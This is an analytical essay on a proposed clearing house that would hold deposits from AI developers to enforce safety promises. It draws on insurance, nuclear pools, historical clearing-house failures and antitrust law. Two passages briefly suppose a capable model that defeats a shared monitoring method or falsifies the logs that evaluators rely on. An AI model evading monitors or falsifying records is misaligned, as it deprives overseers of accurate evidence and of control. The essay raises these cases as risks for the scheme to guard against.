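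A clearing house that enforced safety promises with $160 million of its own money at stake would also prefer not to find breaches that nobody else can see. It could instead lose its stake only when someone else exposed a breach it had failed to report, for example after an accident or through a whistleblower. It would then have a reason to find breaches first.

Kubitza and Oehmke add the question of how many failures a group can absorb. Let n members each owe D and have assets worth H, and suppose that a failed member contributes nothing. If k of them fail, each survivor has to pay nD/(n − k). The group survives as long as that is no more than H, or

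k ≤ n(1 − D/H).

If each of five members owes $100 million and has $130 million, the other four can cover one member's failure by paying $125 million each. After two failures, the remaining three would owe $167 million each and fail too. A group of 100 such members could withstand 23 failures.

In Kubitza and Oehmke's model, the clearing house cannot tell which members have become weak. If only a few have, it should share the losses among members and save them the cost of margin. If many have, it should call for more margin than the weakest can pay, so that they default early, while outsiders will still take over their contracts for a price. The surviving members then have smaller losses to cover. Aas's default is one of their examples, since it followed a margin call on contracts that had time left to run. If weakness is too widespread, even replacing the defaulting members cannot keep everyone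 fully insured.

An early default does not help with safety promises, because nobody else can take over a developer's promise about its own model. A large margin call could also cause a default by a developer that is short of cash but has good safeguards.

### Proposals to make AI developers share losses

#### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), by a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes the closest equivalent to a default fund for AI. If a developer couldn't pay for all the damage it caused, a statute would make the other leading developers pay the rest. The model is the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the policies of a bankrupt insurer. Friedman's starting point is that no developer could pay for the worst accidents. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and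 Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company that can't pay what it owes, which lawyers call *judgment-proof*, has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond its means.

The obvious objection to sharing losses is moral hazard, because a developer might take less care if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. Suppose developer A has $50 billion and its model does $80 billion of damage. Today A would lose its $50 billion and the victims would never recover the other $30 billion. Under the threshold A still loses $50 billion, and the other developers pay the remaining $30 billion. Because A loses the same amount either way, the threshold doesn't change its own incentive to take care, and any improvement has to come from pressure by the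 others.

Friedman is not sure that bankruptcy should be the trigger, because the failed developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its staff and technology. A fixed trigger of, say, $20 billion would keep A in business but spare it $30 billion in this example, which would bring back the moral hazard. He suggests treating the others' payments as loans that A must repay, or denying A government grants. He also argues that the public already bears some moral hazard, and that if rivals bore it instead, they would watch one another more closely for fear of recklessness.

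Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so A could lower its share by buying fewer chips but not by doubling its spending on safeguards. A formula that rewarded safeguards would have to rely on the same evaluations whose weaknesses limit the rest of the scheme.

The proposal also relies on ordinary liability law. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely hold a developer liable, its rivals have little to fear. The proposal gives developers an incentive to monitor one another, but not the access they need to do it. Friedman expects them to negotiate that access, through agreements on safety practices and outside audits, once they have money at risk.

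#### A mutual insurer

Friedman thinks developers might protect themselves from this liability by forming a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Large American law firms have done so although they compete for the same clients. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's accidents and pay for joint safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. All three have a commercial interest because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose business is insuring AI.

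Insurance invites carelessness for the same reason that a default fund does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a longer study that his company did not fund, asks when insurers can reduce harm in spite of this. He first looks for reasons why a company might take too little care without insurance. It may be judgment-proof, for instance, or in a race for customers, or run by overconfident founders. These leave room for an insurer to improve matters. Whether it does depends on how well it uses its tools:

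- making the customer pay the first part of any loss;
- charging more for riskier behaviour;
- inspecting customers and refusing cover to those who ignore its standards;
- investigating claims and rejecting those that break the policy's terms;
- paying for safety research.

Trout finds that some insurers have written safety codes and made customers follow them, while others have set prices too low to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He concludes that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where rare catastrophes would hurt people other than a company's customers, because a company that sells a faulty product already loses business. He recommends that a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, cover a few large AI developers against catastrophic risks only. With no competitor, it would not need to underprice. He thinks this is unlikely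 without a law requiring developers to buy such cover, and the law would have to bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns.

A monopoly mutual addresses the concern about a price war, but the companies it inspects also own it. All five might prefer easy standards and low premiums when most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. The mutual can therefore restrain one careless member more effectively than it can restrain the whole industry if every member is careless.

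Commercial insurers are not a ready alternative. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as pulling back from AI, and some now exclude it from their ordinary policies.

#### Shipping clubs and nuclear pools

Shipowners faced a similar shortage of cover after a British law of 1854 exposed them to new claims, and they began forming mutual clubs the next year. Twelve such clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships against claims by crew, cargo owners, ports and others, according to Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*. Each club pays claims of up to $10 million itself. All twelve share any larger claim, and together they buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for claims up to $3.1 billion. Beyond that, shipowners have promised to contribute more, up to a total of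 about $9 billion.

Pooling could tempt a shipowner to skimp on maintenance. To discourage this, the clubs charge more to owners who neglect training or safety rules, or withdraw their cover. Many countries require ships to have this insurance, so an owner without it may be unable to trade. An AI clearing house could expel a developer, but the developer could go on building models.

Afroze proposes compulsory pools for companies that make or use AI agents in finance, health care and hiring. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million, and all of them would share the cost of claims between $50 million and $500 million. Victims would apply to the pool without having to prove fault, and the pool would recover the money from any member whose negligence caused the harm. Recovering money from negligent members is a stronger safeguard against moral hazard than hoping that members will police one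 another.

Nuclear power is the precedent for larger accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and also promise to contribute if an accident anywhere in the industry costs more than that insurance covers. The Act limits their total liability, and critics usually object that this leaves operators no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. Defenders reply that no company would have built reactors without a limit and that safety regulators can require the precautions operators would otherwise neglect. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on this arrangement to propose a plan with three tiers. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones.

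The insurers of fleets and reactors had past experience to draw on when judging risk. Ships sink every year, for example, so the clubs can learn what makes one dangerous. A pool of AI developers would have no such record for the accidents that matter most to it, because they have not happened yet.

### A fund for five developers

In an example with invented figures, developers A to E have each posted the $4 billion deposit, and the clearing house has $100 million of its own capital at risk. The clearing house judges that an extreme but plausible breach by any of the five would do $10 billion of damage to the public. The fund pays only the public, because paying the rivals would just return their own money.

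A fund that covers two failures needs 2 × ($10 billion − $4 billion) = $12 billion, or $2.4 billion from each developer. Covering one failure would take half as much. In a market of 100 equally risky members, the two-failure fund would still be $12 billion, but each member would contribute only $120 million.

| What happens (all in $ billions) | Damage | Paid by those who failed | Clearing house | Paid by the others | Unpaid |
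|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 10 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| A and B fail | 20 | 12.8 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| All five fail | 50 | 32 | 0.1 | – | 17.9 |
| A causes damage on the scale of Katrina | 125 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 108.9 |

In the first row, B, C, D and E lose $875 million each. With 100 members, each survivor would lose about $58 million. In the second row, C, D and E lose almost everything they have put into the fund.

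#### Would the others keep watch?

Suppose closer inspection of A would cut the yearly chance of its $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. That is worth $8.75 million a year to each rival, $35 million to the four together, and $100 million to everyone including the public. If the inspection costs $20 million, no rival will pay for it alone. The four would gain by paying for it jointly, which is a reason to have the clearing house inspect A and split the bill among them. If it costs $50 million, even the four together would refuse, although the benefit to everyone would still be $100 million.

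Friedman's scheme would give the rivals more at stake, because they would owe everything that A could not pay. But as with the fund, a rival could still profit from A's failure. Members of the wheat market gained little when the miller went under, but if A's accident sent $1 billion of business to B, B would come out $125 million ahead after paying its $875 million, and would have no financial reason to prevent the accident. A's accident could also hurt B's business. Trout lists the damage that an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to the whole industry's reputation, and a government that shut down A's model might well shut down B's.

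A's own incentives depend on whether the clearing house can recover the money from it afterwards. If B to E pay the $3.5 billion and nobody recovers it from A, A avoids part of the cost of its carelessness. A company with Anthropic's cash could repay the whole sum. The fund would then pay victims quickly and collect later, as Nasdaq did with Aas, and would add little moral hazard. It would be a real subsidy only for a developer that could not repay.

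#### When one flaw affects everybody

The fund covers two failures, and a third in the same year would exhaust it. If each of the five developers has an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance of three or more failures is about 0.008%, or once in 13,000 years. But suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as a monitoring method that a capable model can defeat. Each year there is then a 1% chance that the flaw makes all five fail, and each developer has a separate 1% chance of failing. Each developer's total chance of failing is still about 2%, but the fund now runs out about once a century.

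Biais and colleagues say pooling cannot insure against this risk, which may also be the more realistic case. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that reliance on a few model providers exposes insurers to the risk of many losses at once, and the five developers here are those providers. They hire from the same pool of researchers and often work with the same evaluators.

Some measures that reduce ordinary risk would make shared failures more likely. Friedman hopes that joint liability will lead developers to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, and the mutual would pool safety research. A shared tool that is better than what each developer had before makes them all safer on average, but any fault in it affects all five. The clearing house could require members to keep at least one safeguard that differs from their rivals', though this would lower quality somewhat.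 It could also make the fund large enough to cover the failure of all five, which would take $30 billion, or $6 billion each. No developer would then be relying on the others, so each might as well post its own $10 billion deposit instead of paying into a common pool.

#### Losses larger than the fund

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix by changing the rules. To cover $125 billion of damage by one developer, the five would each have to put in about $24 billion on top of their deposits. To cover a pandemic as costly as Covid-19, they would each need $3.2 trillion. Taking all of A's assets would cover less than A's market value before the accident, because its shares would be worth far less afterward.

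Unlimited liability for the other four members would raise more money, but European clearing rules require that a default not expose other members to losses they "cannot anticipate or control". This is sensible because a company with unlimited liability for a rival's mistakes will try to leave before it has to pay. Friedman's statute would have to stop members from leaving, which a voluntary clearing house could not do.

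GovAI thinks insurers could offer AI cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Any backstop brings back the original problem, because a developer that expects a rescue takes less care. Trout calls this *charity hazard*. The government could charge for its guarantee and require inspections, but it would then be doing most of the clearing house's intended job. The size of the fund would not matter for the worst outcomes, in which very large numbers of people die.

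#### Victims outside the clearing house

A clearing house for wheat owes its money to its members, who sit on its committees and complain if it pays late. The people an AI model harms would have no vote on what counts as a breach or on how much the fund should hold. Members B to E would decide both, knowing that every dollar paid to a victim comes out of their own contributions. The shipping clubs also pay outsiders, but those outsiders can enforce their claims through courts and compulsory-insurance laws.

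The rules could let victims claim from the fund directly, as Afroze proposes for her pools, but victims would have to prove a breach, because a clearing house pays when a member breaks its promise. A developer can keep every promise in the specimen contract and still cause an accident. If A's model wrecked a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to show that A had used the model without the required safeguards, and A would hold nearly all the evidence. A mutual insurer could pay for the damage without proof of a breach. Compensation for the public therefore fits better in a compulsory mutual with a government layer above it. The clearing house could then hold each developer's deposit separately, to deter breaches, and would need a default fund only for small shortfalls.

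## Who would join, run it and rule on breaches

Traders were slow to join clearing houses that guaranteed contracts. Coffee traders in Le Havre set up the first in 1882, according to *The Value of Central Clearing* (Vuillemey, 2020). Grain exchanges in Minneapolis, Kansas City and Duluth followed between 1891 and 1909. Chicago, which by one estimate handled six-sevenths of American futures trading, held out until 1925.

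### Why Chicago's grain traders held out

Until then, Chicago's traders settled many of their contracts in "rings". Suppose the merchant has sold wheat to the miller, who has sold the same amount to the bakery. In a ring, the miller settles the price difference and drops out, and the merchant delivers directly to the bakery. The miller no longer ties up margin on two contracts that cancel out. But the bakery could refuse to join the ring, and if it agreed, it then depended on the merchant instead of the miller. *Origins of the Modern Exchange Clearinghouse* (Moser, 1994) points out that members had to judge one another's solvency without seeing the other contracts each held. When the trader George Phillips went bankrupt in 1902, the losses reached 748 members, more than 42% of the exchange.

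Even so, the members voted against a new clearing system four times.

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 75 | 656 |
| 1915 | 272 | 528 |
| 1920 | 228 | 502 |
| 1922 | 418 | 423 |
| 1925 | 601 | 281 |

Moser reports two main objections. The first was that anti-gambling laws prohibited trades in which nobody intended to deliver, and a clearing house never intends to deliver wheat. The Supreme Court largely settled that question in 1905, so the gambling laws can't explain the landslide of 1911. The second was that members wanted to keep their positions secret. This objection lost its force in 1923, when new federal rules made traders report their positions to the Department of Agriculture unless a clearing member reported for them, usually as part of a total. Traders could then choose whether to reveal their business to the government or to a clearing house they controlled. Baker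 also reports the explanation that large firms with good credit did not want to lose that advantage or subsidise weaker firms.

Moser stresses that regulators did not impose the clearing house, but they did make the alternative less attractive. The Secretary of Agriculture was also pressing for a clearing house in 1925, after a trader or group had cornered the market. AI developers guard their training methods at least as closely as grain traders guarded their positions, so a law that made them show those methods to a government agency might do more to bring them into a clearing house than any argument about safety.

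The exchange could enforce its rules because members needed it to do business. From 1863 it suspended anyone who failed to perform a contract, and the suspension lasted until he settled. Losing access to the clearing house also hurt members, even when it handled only payments. One member wrote in 1906 that exclusion "started a run on my firm". His creditors wanted their money at once, and his debtors refused to pay.

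Governments applied stronger pressure after the 2008 crisis. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that standardised swaps should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012, and that uncleared contracts should carry higher capital requirements. The United States and the European Union passed laws to carry this out. According to Baker, some large banks and clearing houses then wanted to require members to have as much as $5 billion in capital, but American regulators capped the requirement at $50 million. A $4 billion deposit for AI developers would similarly keep out almost any start-up.

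### What a developer could lose

An AI developer expelled from the clearing house could go on training and selling models, whereas an expelled grain trader could not trade on the exchange floor. The clearing house would need someone else to impose consequences on developers it expelled.

Cloud companies could refuse to serve expelled developers, at least those without their own data centres. This would let a cloud company that builds its own models cut off a competitor with the clearing house's approval. Insurers could refuse cover, but a developer, unlike many shipowners, can do business without it. Governments could buy only from members, which might work on a company with large public contracts if the government was willing to give up the best available model when its maker was expelled.

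A legal benefit might be more attractive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who submit to a licensed private overseer be protected from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing their models. Membership would be voluntary, and the value of this protection would depend on how often courts held developers liable without it.

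Compulsory membership comes closest to the power the old exchange had. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes that Congress require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory body, which could bar a company from operating in extreme cases. This is a fuller version of the FINRA-like scheme he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Mark. Without such a law, an expelled developer would lose only its rivals' promises and perhaps some reputation, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the deposit.

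### Developers outside the clearing house

Some developers would remain outside the scheme even if the United States made membership compulsory. If membership were voluntary, others could stay out by not signing, as most of the world's AI companies did not sign the White House accord.

Their progress makes membership less valuable. Take the payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma as billions of dollars a year. A developer that holds back earns 3 if its competitors also hold back and 0 if they don't, and without an agreement it earns 1. Let s be the share of its competition that the agreement covers, and suppose its earnings fall in proportion as s falls. With q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, membership costs an honest developer $0.56 billion a year. Staying in is worthwhile if

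3s − 0.56 ≥ 1,

so the agreement has to cover at least 52% of the competition. If it covers only 30%, the developer gains $660 million a year by leaving.

This assumes that the agreement ends when a member leaves. If the others remained bound, the leaver would do much better. With no outsiders, it would earn 5 by leaving and 2.44 by staying, so every member would want to be the one that left. The contract must therefore release the others when a member resigns, as well as when one breaches. It also needs a long notice period, during which the clearing house keeps the deposit. Otherwise a developer could train a powerful model while it was a member, then resign and start using the model within days.

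Chinese developers would be the hardest to bring in. A neutral bank could hold their deposits, but foreign evaluators would also need offices inside their companies, and a tribunal would need the power to make the bank pay. These arrangements would almost certainly require the consent of the American and Chinese governments. An American clearing house would have to choose promises its members could keep even as Chinese companies caught up.

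Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't keep the specimen promise even if they want to. The promise requires a developer to monitor its model, be able to shut it down and protect its weights from theft. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of these for other people's copies. Ball notes that users with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power. An open-weight publisher could join only if it promised not to publish models above the agreed ability level. Outsiders can easily measure its progress, though, because they can download and test each model.

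The members could use those tests to protect themselves. Their contract might suspend the promise if any outsider released a model above the agreed level without safeguards. This would make members more willing to sign, but any careless outsider could then end the agreement.

The number of outsiders would probably also grow. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold in 12 months. At that rate, if a model at the agreed level costs $1 billion to train this year, an equivalent one would cost about $100 million next year, which many more companies could afford. The clearing house could raise the level each year so that it covered only the leaders, but the rules would then no longer cover models it had considered dangerous a year earlier. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers change their models almost every week. This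 would simplify membership, though the contract would still have to specify which models needed safeguards.

### Paris, 1974: a clearing house protects its largest member

A clearing house with five members could not keep working if it lost many of them. The Caisse de Liquidation in Paris had 35 brokers as members, but by November 1974 one of them, Nataf, held 56% of the bets that sugar prices would rise. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) uses archival records to reconstruct what happened when prices fell.

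Nataf had placed its bets for about 600 small investors, many of whom stopped paying their margin calls. On 25 November its account at the clearing house was overdrawn by 2 million francs, against initial margin of 74 million. The clearing house could have declared a default and started selling, but it waited a week and let Nataf place new orders, including 130 to buy more sugar. By the time it declared the default on 2 December, the shortfall was larger than the initial margin.

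The clearing house then joined the brokers' association in asking the government to close the market, and the minister of commerce agreed. Under Article 22 of the market's rules, if the market closed because of exceptional circumstances such as war, every contract would be settled at the average price of the previous 20 trading days. That average was about 7,400 francs a tonne, while the latest price was 6,217. At the higher price Nataf would not have been in default, and the traders who had bet correctly on a fall would have paid for its rescue.

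Those traders offered to take over Nataf's contracts at 6,217 francs. The sale would have cost the clearing house 8.1 million francs of its 31.8 million in equity, and the market could have reopened quickly. The clearing house refused. As the price of sugar kept falling, the traders lowered their offer to 5,700 francs, and the clearing house refused again. In June 1975 France's highest administrative court overturned the closure, and the clearing house could not cover its losses. The large shareholders eventually sold their shares for one franc each.

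Bignon and Vuillemey attribute these decisions to limited liability. Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so when a company is close to ruin, they may prefer a gamble that could save everything to a sale that locks in a loss. This explains the refusal of 5,700 francs better than the refusal of 6,217, because the shares were worthless at any price below about 5,900. Accepting 6,217 would have left shareholders with 23.7 million francs, while refusing would have left them with 31.8 million if the court upheld Article 22 and probably nothing if it didn't. The gamble was worthwhile only if they thought its chance of success was above 75%. A lower court did support the closure on 11 December, so they may have been that confident.

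The managers' own interests may also have mattered. The clearing house's president was a former broker whose firm still had a small bet on rising prices. The president of the brokers' association ran the firm with the second-largest such bet, after Nataf.

### Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong

The other two failures also involved a few very large positions. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) describes how Loo Cheng Ghee, a trader in Kuala Lumpur, sold large amounts of palm oil that he did not have. On 22 February 1984 the clearing house asked his broker to limit his trading, so he spread it among five more brokers. The exchange did not impose emergency limits until 12 March, and all six brokers defaulted over the next two days. (The BIS dates this failure to 1983.) Board members reportedly held palm oil contracts themselves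 and felt too conflicted to act sooner. A year later, trading was down by more than 95%.

In Hong Kong, Robert Ng and a few associates held more than half of the bets that the stock market would rise. One company ran the exchange, another set the margins, and a third guaranteed the contracts. On 19 October 1987 the market fell by about 11%, more than the initial margin of roughly 8% could cover. The clearing house promptly made a large margin call and collected more than 96% of it. But after Wall Street crashed that night, members failed to pay nearly 30% of what they owed, which was more than the guarantor had. The government, the guarantor's shareholders and the exchange's members provided a HK$2 billion rescue. The managers in Hong Kong acted much faster than those in Paris, but they had let the positions grow too large for any margin call to solve the problem.

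### Who should own it

If the developers owned the clearing house, they would lose money when a member failed, so they would have some reason to be strict. But when a developer was accused of a breach, every director would represent either that developer or one of its rivals. Directors may hesitate when a decision affects their own business, as the Kuala Lumpur case shows. All five developers might also prefer easy standards, as with a mutual insurer.

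Investors who owned the clearing house would have no models to protect. But in the 1880s, established London traders opposed a plan for a clearing house with shares on the stock exchange, partly because it would change how they had traded for decades, according to *The Risk Controllers*. Investors also want fees, and Baker notes that clearing houses have a reason to keep margins low, to encourage trading and to compete with one another. The evidence from Paris is more favourable to investors, at least in good times. Bignon and Vuillemey found that the clearing house's shares rose 2.3% more than market movements would predict within five days of an increase in initial margin. The estimate comes from only eight increases, but it suggests shareholders wanted more protection before the crisis.

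A public owner of the clearing house could consider the people an unsafe model might harm. It would also face pressure to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones, and it might depend on an accused developer's models for its own work. The French minister who closed the sugar market gave the clearing house what it wanted, even though he did not own it.

Bignon and Vuillemey recommend giving more influence to the traders who most need the market to continue. In Paris these were the sugar producers, whose association and the beet growers' together paid 15 million francs towards the final settlement. An AI clearing house might give board seats to large customers and insurers, who would suffer from an accident but gain nothing from a breach. Bignon and Vuillemey also favour strict rules over managers' judgment when a member is close to failure. The rulebook could declare a developer in default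 automatically if its payment hadn't arrived by noon. Such a rule works for missed payments, but somebody has to judge whether a shutdown procedure worked.

### How the swaps market rules on defaults

Credit default swaps also depend on someone's judgment, because it is not always clear whether a borrower has failed to meet its obligations. The industry set up *determinations committees* in 2009 to make these rulings, according to ISDA (2025), the derivatives trade association. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), explains in *Strengthening DC Governance* that clearing would be impossible without a single ruling for everyone. If a clearing house bought protection from bank Z and sold the same protection to bank V, and only V's contract paid out, the clearing house would have to find the money itself. An AI clearing house that had promised four developers compensation for A's breach would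 face the same danger.

The committees' voting members are mostly banks and investment funds that trade in this market. According to DC Administration Services (2026), the Americas committee had eight banks and three investment firms as voting members from 29 April 2026, including Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Elliott. The clearing houses ICE Clear Credit and LCH SA are members in a separate category. A ruling needs an 80% majority. If all 11 members vote, nine have to agree, so any three can block a ruling. If three do so, the question goes to an external panel of independent senior people from the market.

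That happened with the Portuguese bank Novo Banco, when the committee couldn't reach 80% on whether a government intervention had triggered the swaps, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*. The experts disagreed even though the rules defined such an event in advance and the facts were much easier to establish than the inner workings of an AI model. Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports that an external panel acted on a dispute about debt restructuring as recently as December 2025.

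Members of these committees may gain or lose from their own rulings. Recent reforms have tried to reduce such conflicts, according to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). One reform gave a separate governance committee the power to change the rules. Under the proposal in ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025), this committee would have 15 to 20 members, who could change a rule only with an 80% vote and after consulting the market. They could not change the rules for a case already under way. A similar restriction would stop an AI clearing house from rewriting its safety test while deciding whether a developer had failed it.

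But the committees would be a poor model for choosing the AI tribunal's judges. Developer A's four rivals would all have a motive to find it guilty, just as they would have a motive to quote a high chance of a breach. Or they might all acquit it, if each feared being accused next. An 80% rule would not help when all four had the same interest, so the external panel should hear these cases from the start.

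The panel would also need a deadline. If it took three months to rule, a developer in breach could use its model for most of that time. The rules might require a provisional decision within two weeks of the second evaluator's report, and a final one a month later.

### A self-regulatory body for AI

Thomas gives rule-making and enforcement to a single body, but puts a government agency above it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that in April included every major American developer except xAI, would become the self-regulatory organisation. It would write the rules and could fine a developer or suspend its model. The developer could appeal to the agency and then to the courts. If the organisation failed to act, the agency could itself sue the developer.

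A body with these powers would need a clearing house much less. If a developer can pay, a $4 billion fine deters it as well as a $4 billion deposit does, without tying up money beforehand. Suspension would also stop the dangerous use. A deposit would still be useful against a developer that was running out of cash or likely to fight the fine for years.

Thomas accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members could fall under their control. FINRA, his model, has more than 3,000 members, and American regulators require most of its directors to be independent of the industry. He would add protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene. He also argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. That is true of their public conduct, but they can still hide what they do with their internal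 models. Mark says in his forum post that many details of governance remain unspecified.

Ball would instead have the government license several competing private bodies. Competition might produce better tests, but developers could choose the most lenient body, as Weil fears they would with auditors. Thomas notes that in one version of this idea, if a body lost its licence because of one member's serious lapse, every member would lose its legal protection. This would give members a reason to watch one another, but it would also make the government reluctant to withdraw a licence, because careful developers would lose their protection too.

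### Keeping the verdict away from the money

The Paris clearing house decided when Nataf was in default, held Nataf's money and stood to lose its own. Finance usually combines these roles, which does little harm as long as anyone can see whether a payment has arrived. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) separates them in a protocol for AI agents that buy goods, write code or hire other agents.

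The parties first sign a precise statement of the task, the evidence that will count and what happens to the money. As the agent works, it and outside sources record evidence, such as test results or receipts. Several different verifiers, some software and some human, then judge the work separately. The protocol combines their verdicts, giving more weight to those based on stronger evidence. It then instructs an escrow service or other payment system, which moves the money but plays no part in the verdict.

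Each contract sets a minimum standard of evidence for any significant payment. In the specimen contract, a record made by the evaluator might meet the standard, but a model's account of its own behaviour would not. This would protect A from losing $4 billion because of a rumour from a rival. It would not help if A's model had falsified the logs before the evaluator copied them, because the standard covers only the type of evidence, not whether it is accurate.

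De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for Evolutionairy AI, describe their clearing function as neutral. Separating it from the escrow account removes one conflict of interest, but someone still has to choose and pay the verifiers. For the five developers, a public agency could appoint the panel for fixed terms, with fees that don't depend on its verdicts, and a bank could hold the deposits.

In RAILS, a decision stays provisional until the time for appeals has run out. That works for a deposit, which a bank can freeze for a month at little cost to A and then return with interest. It works less well for an order to stop using a model. If A has to stop during the appeal and wins after two months, it can't recover the lost research time, and its rivals may have overtaken it. If the panel lets A keep using the model until the appeal is over, A may have finished training the successor by the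 time it loses.

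## Whether the law would permit and enforce it

A developer that lost its deposit could challenge the decision of the clearing house's panel in court. It might argue that the whole contract was illegal, because the law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. It might also argue that the forfeit was a penalty, which American courts often refuse to enforce. If the developer went bankrupt, its other creditors would want the deposit.

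### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification.

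The classic statement of the rule of reason comes from *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). Members of Chicago's grain exchange had agreed that once the day's trading ended, they would buy grain on its way to the city only at that day's closing bid. The government called this price-fixing, but the Supreme Court upheld the agreement. It reasoned that every exchange rule restrains trade, so judges have to ask whether a rule promotes competition or suppresses it. Whether a court would treat a clearing house for AI developers the same way depends on what its members promise.

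A promise to test carries the least antitrust risk. If each developer runs an agreed test and then decides for itself whether to release the model, the agreement resembles a product standard, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to those. The main danger is that the members choose a test that small rivals can't afford. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused them immunity from an antitrust suit.

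A promise to share findings is a little riskier, because a report warning rivals about a dangerous ability might also reveal what an unreleased model can do and when it will be ready. In April Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. A clearing house could reduce the risk by telling the other members only that one member's safeguards had failed a test.

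A promise to slow down is the most exposed to an antitrust challenge, because it looks like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have a league, but it still struck down the limit on televised football games. AI developers can make their products without one another, so they would have trouble making the same argument. Agreeing to slow innovation can also violate antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

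The specimen contract falls in between. It sets no quota, and a developer may use a model as soon as the evaluator has confirmed its safeguards, so developers could still compete to build safeguards faster. A court might see this as a minimum standard of quality. Coordinated pausing would be harder to defend, because one developer has to stop work when another's model fails a test, even if its own model has passed. Amodei's limit on the rate of progress would be harder still to defend. No court has ruled on any of these arrangements.

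Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and judges may not decide otherwise for one industry. The developers' best reply would be that customers want safe models but can't recognise them, so a common standard helps them choose, which is a benefit to competition. It is less clear whether a court could count protecting strangers whom a rogue model might harm. Felstead thinks judges might be more charitable to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders.

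### Deposits and cartels

Cartel members face the same dilemma as the developers and have used similar remedies. The International Steel Cartel, which European producers formed in 1926, gave each national group a quota and charged it $4 for every ton over the quota.

A deposit doesn't change whether an agreement is legal, but it makes the agreement much easier to prove. A developer that slows down by itself commits no offence, and one that slows down after its rivals do can say it made its own decision. It can't say this if it has posted a $4 billion deposit that it loses by speeding up. The "real quagmire", according to Felstead, is that the commitment, verification and consequences for defection that make a pause work also show that the companies have a potentially unlawful agreement.

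The Supreme Court has been hostile to private enforcement of this kind. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. It audited its members' books, fined those who broke the rules, and ran its own courts to decide whether a dress was a copy. The guild argued that copying was wrong, but in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Court still held the scheme unlawful and counted the private courts against it.

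Five developers that each sign with a clearing house, knowing that the other four are signing too, have probably made an agreement with one another, even though each contract is with the clearing house. If they own the clearing house jointly, its decisions can also count as theirs, as the Supreme Court held about a company owned by American football teams in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010).

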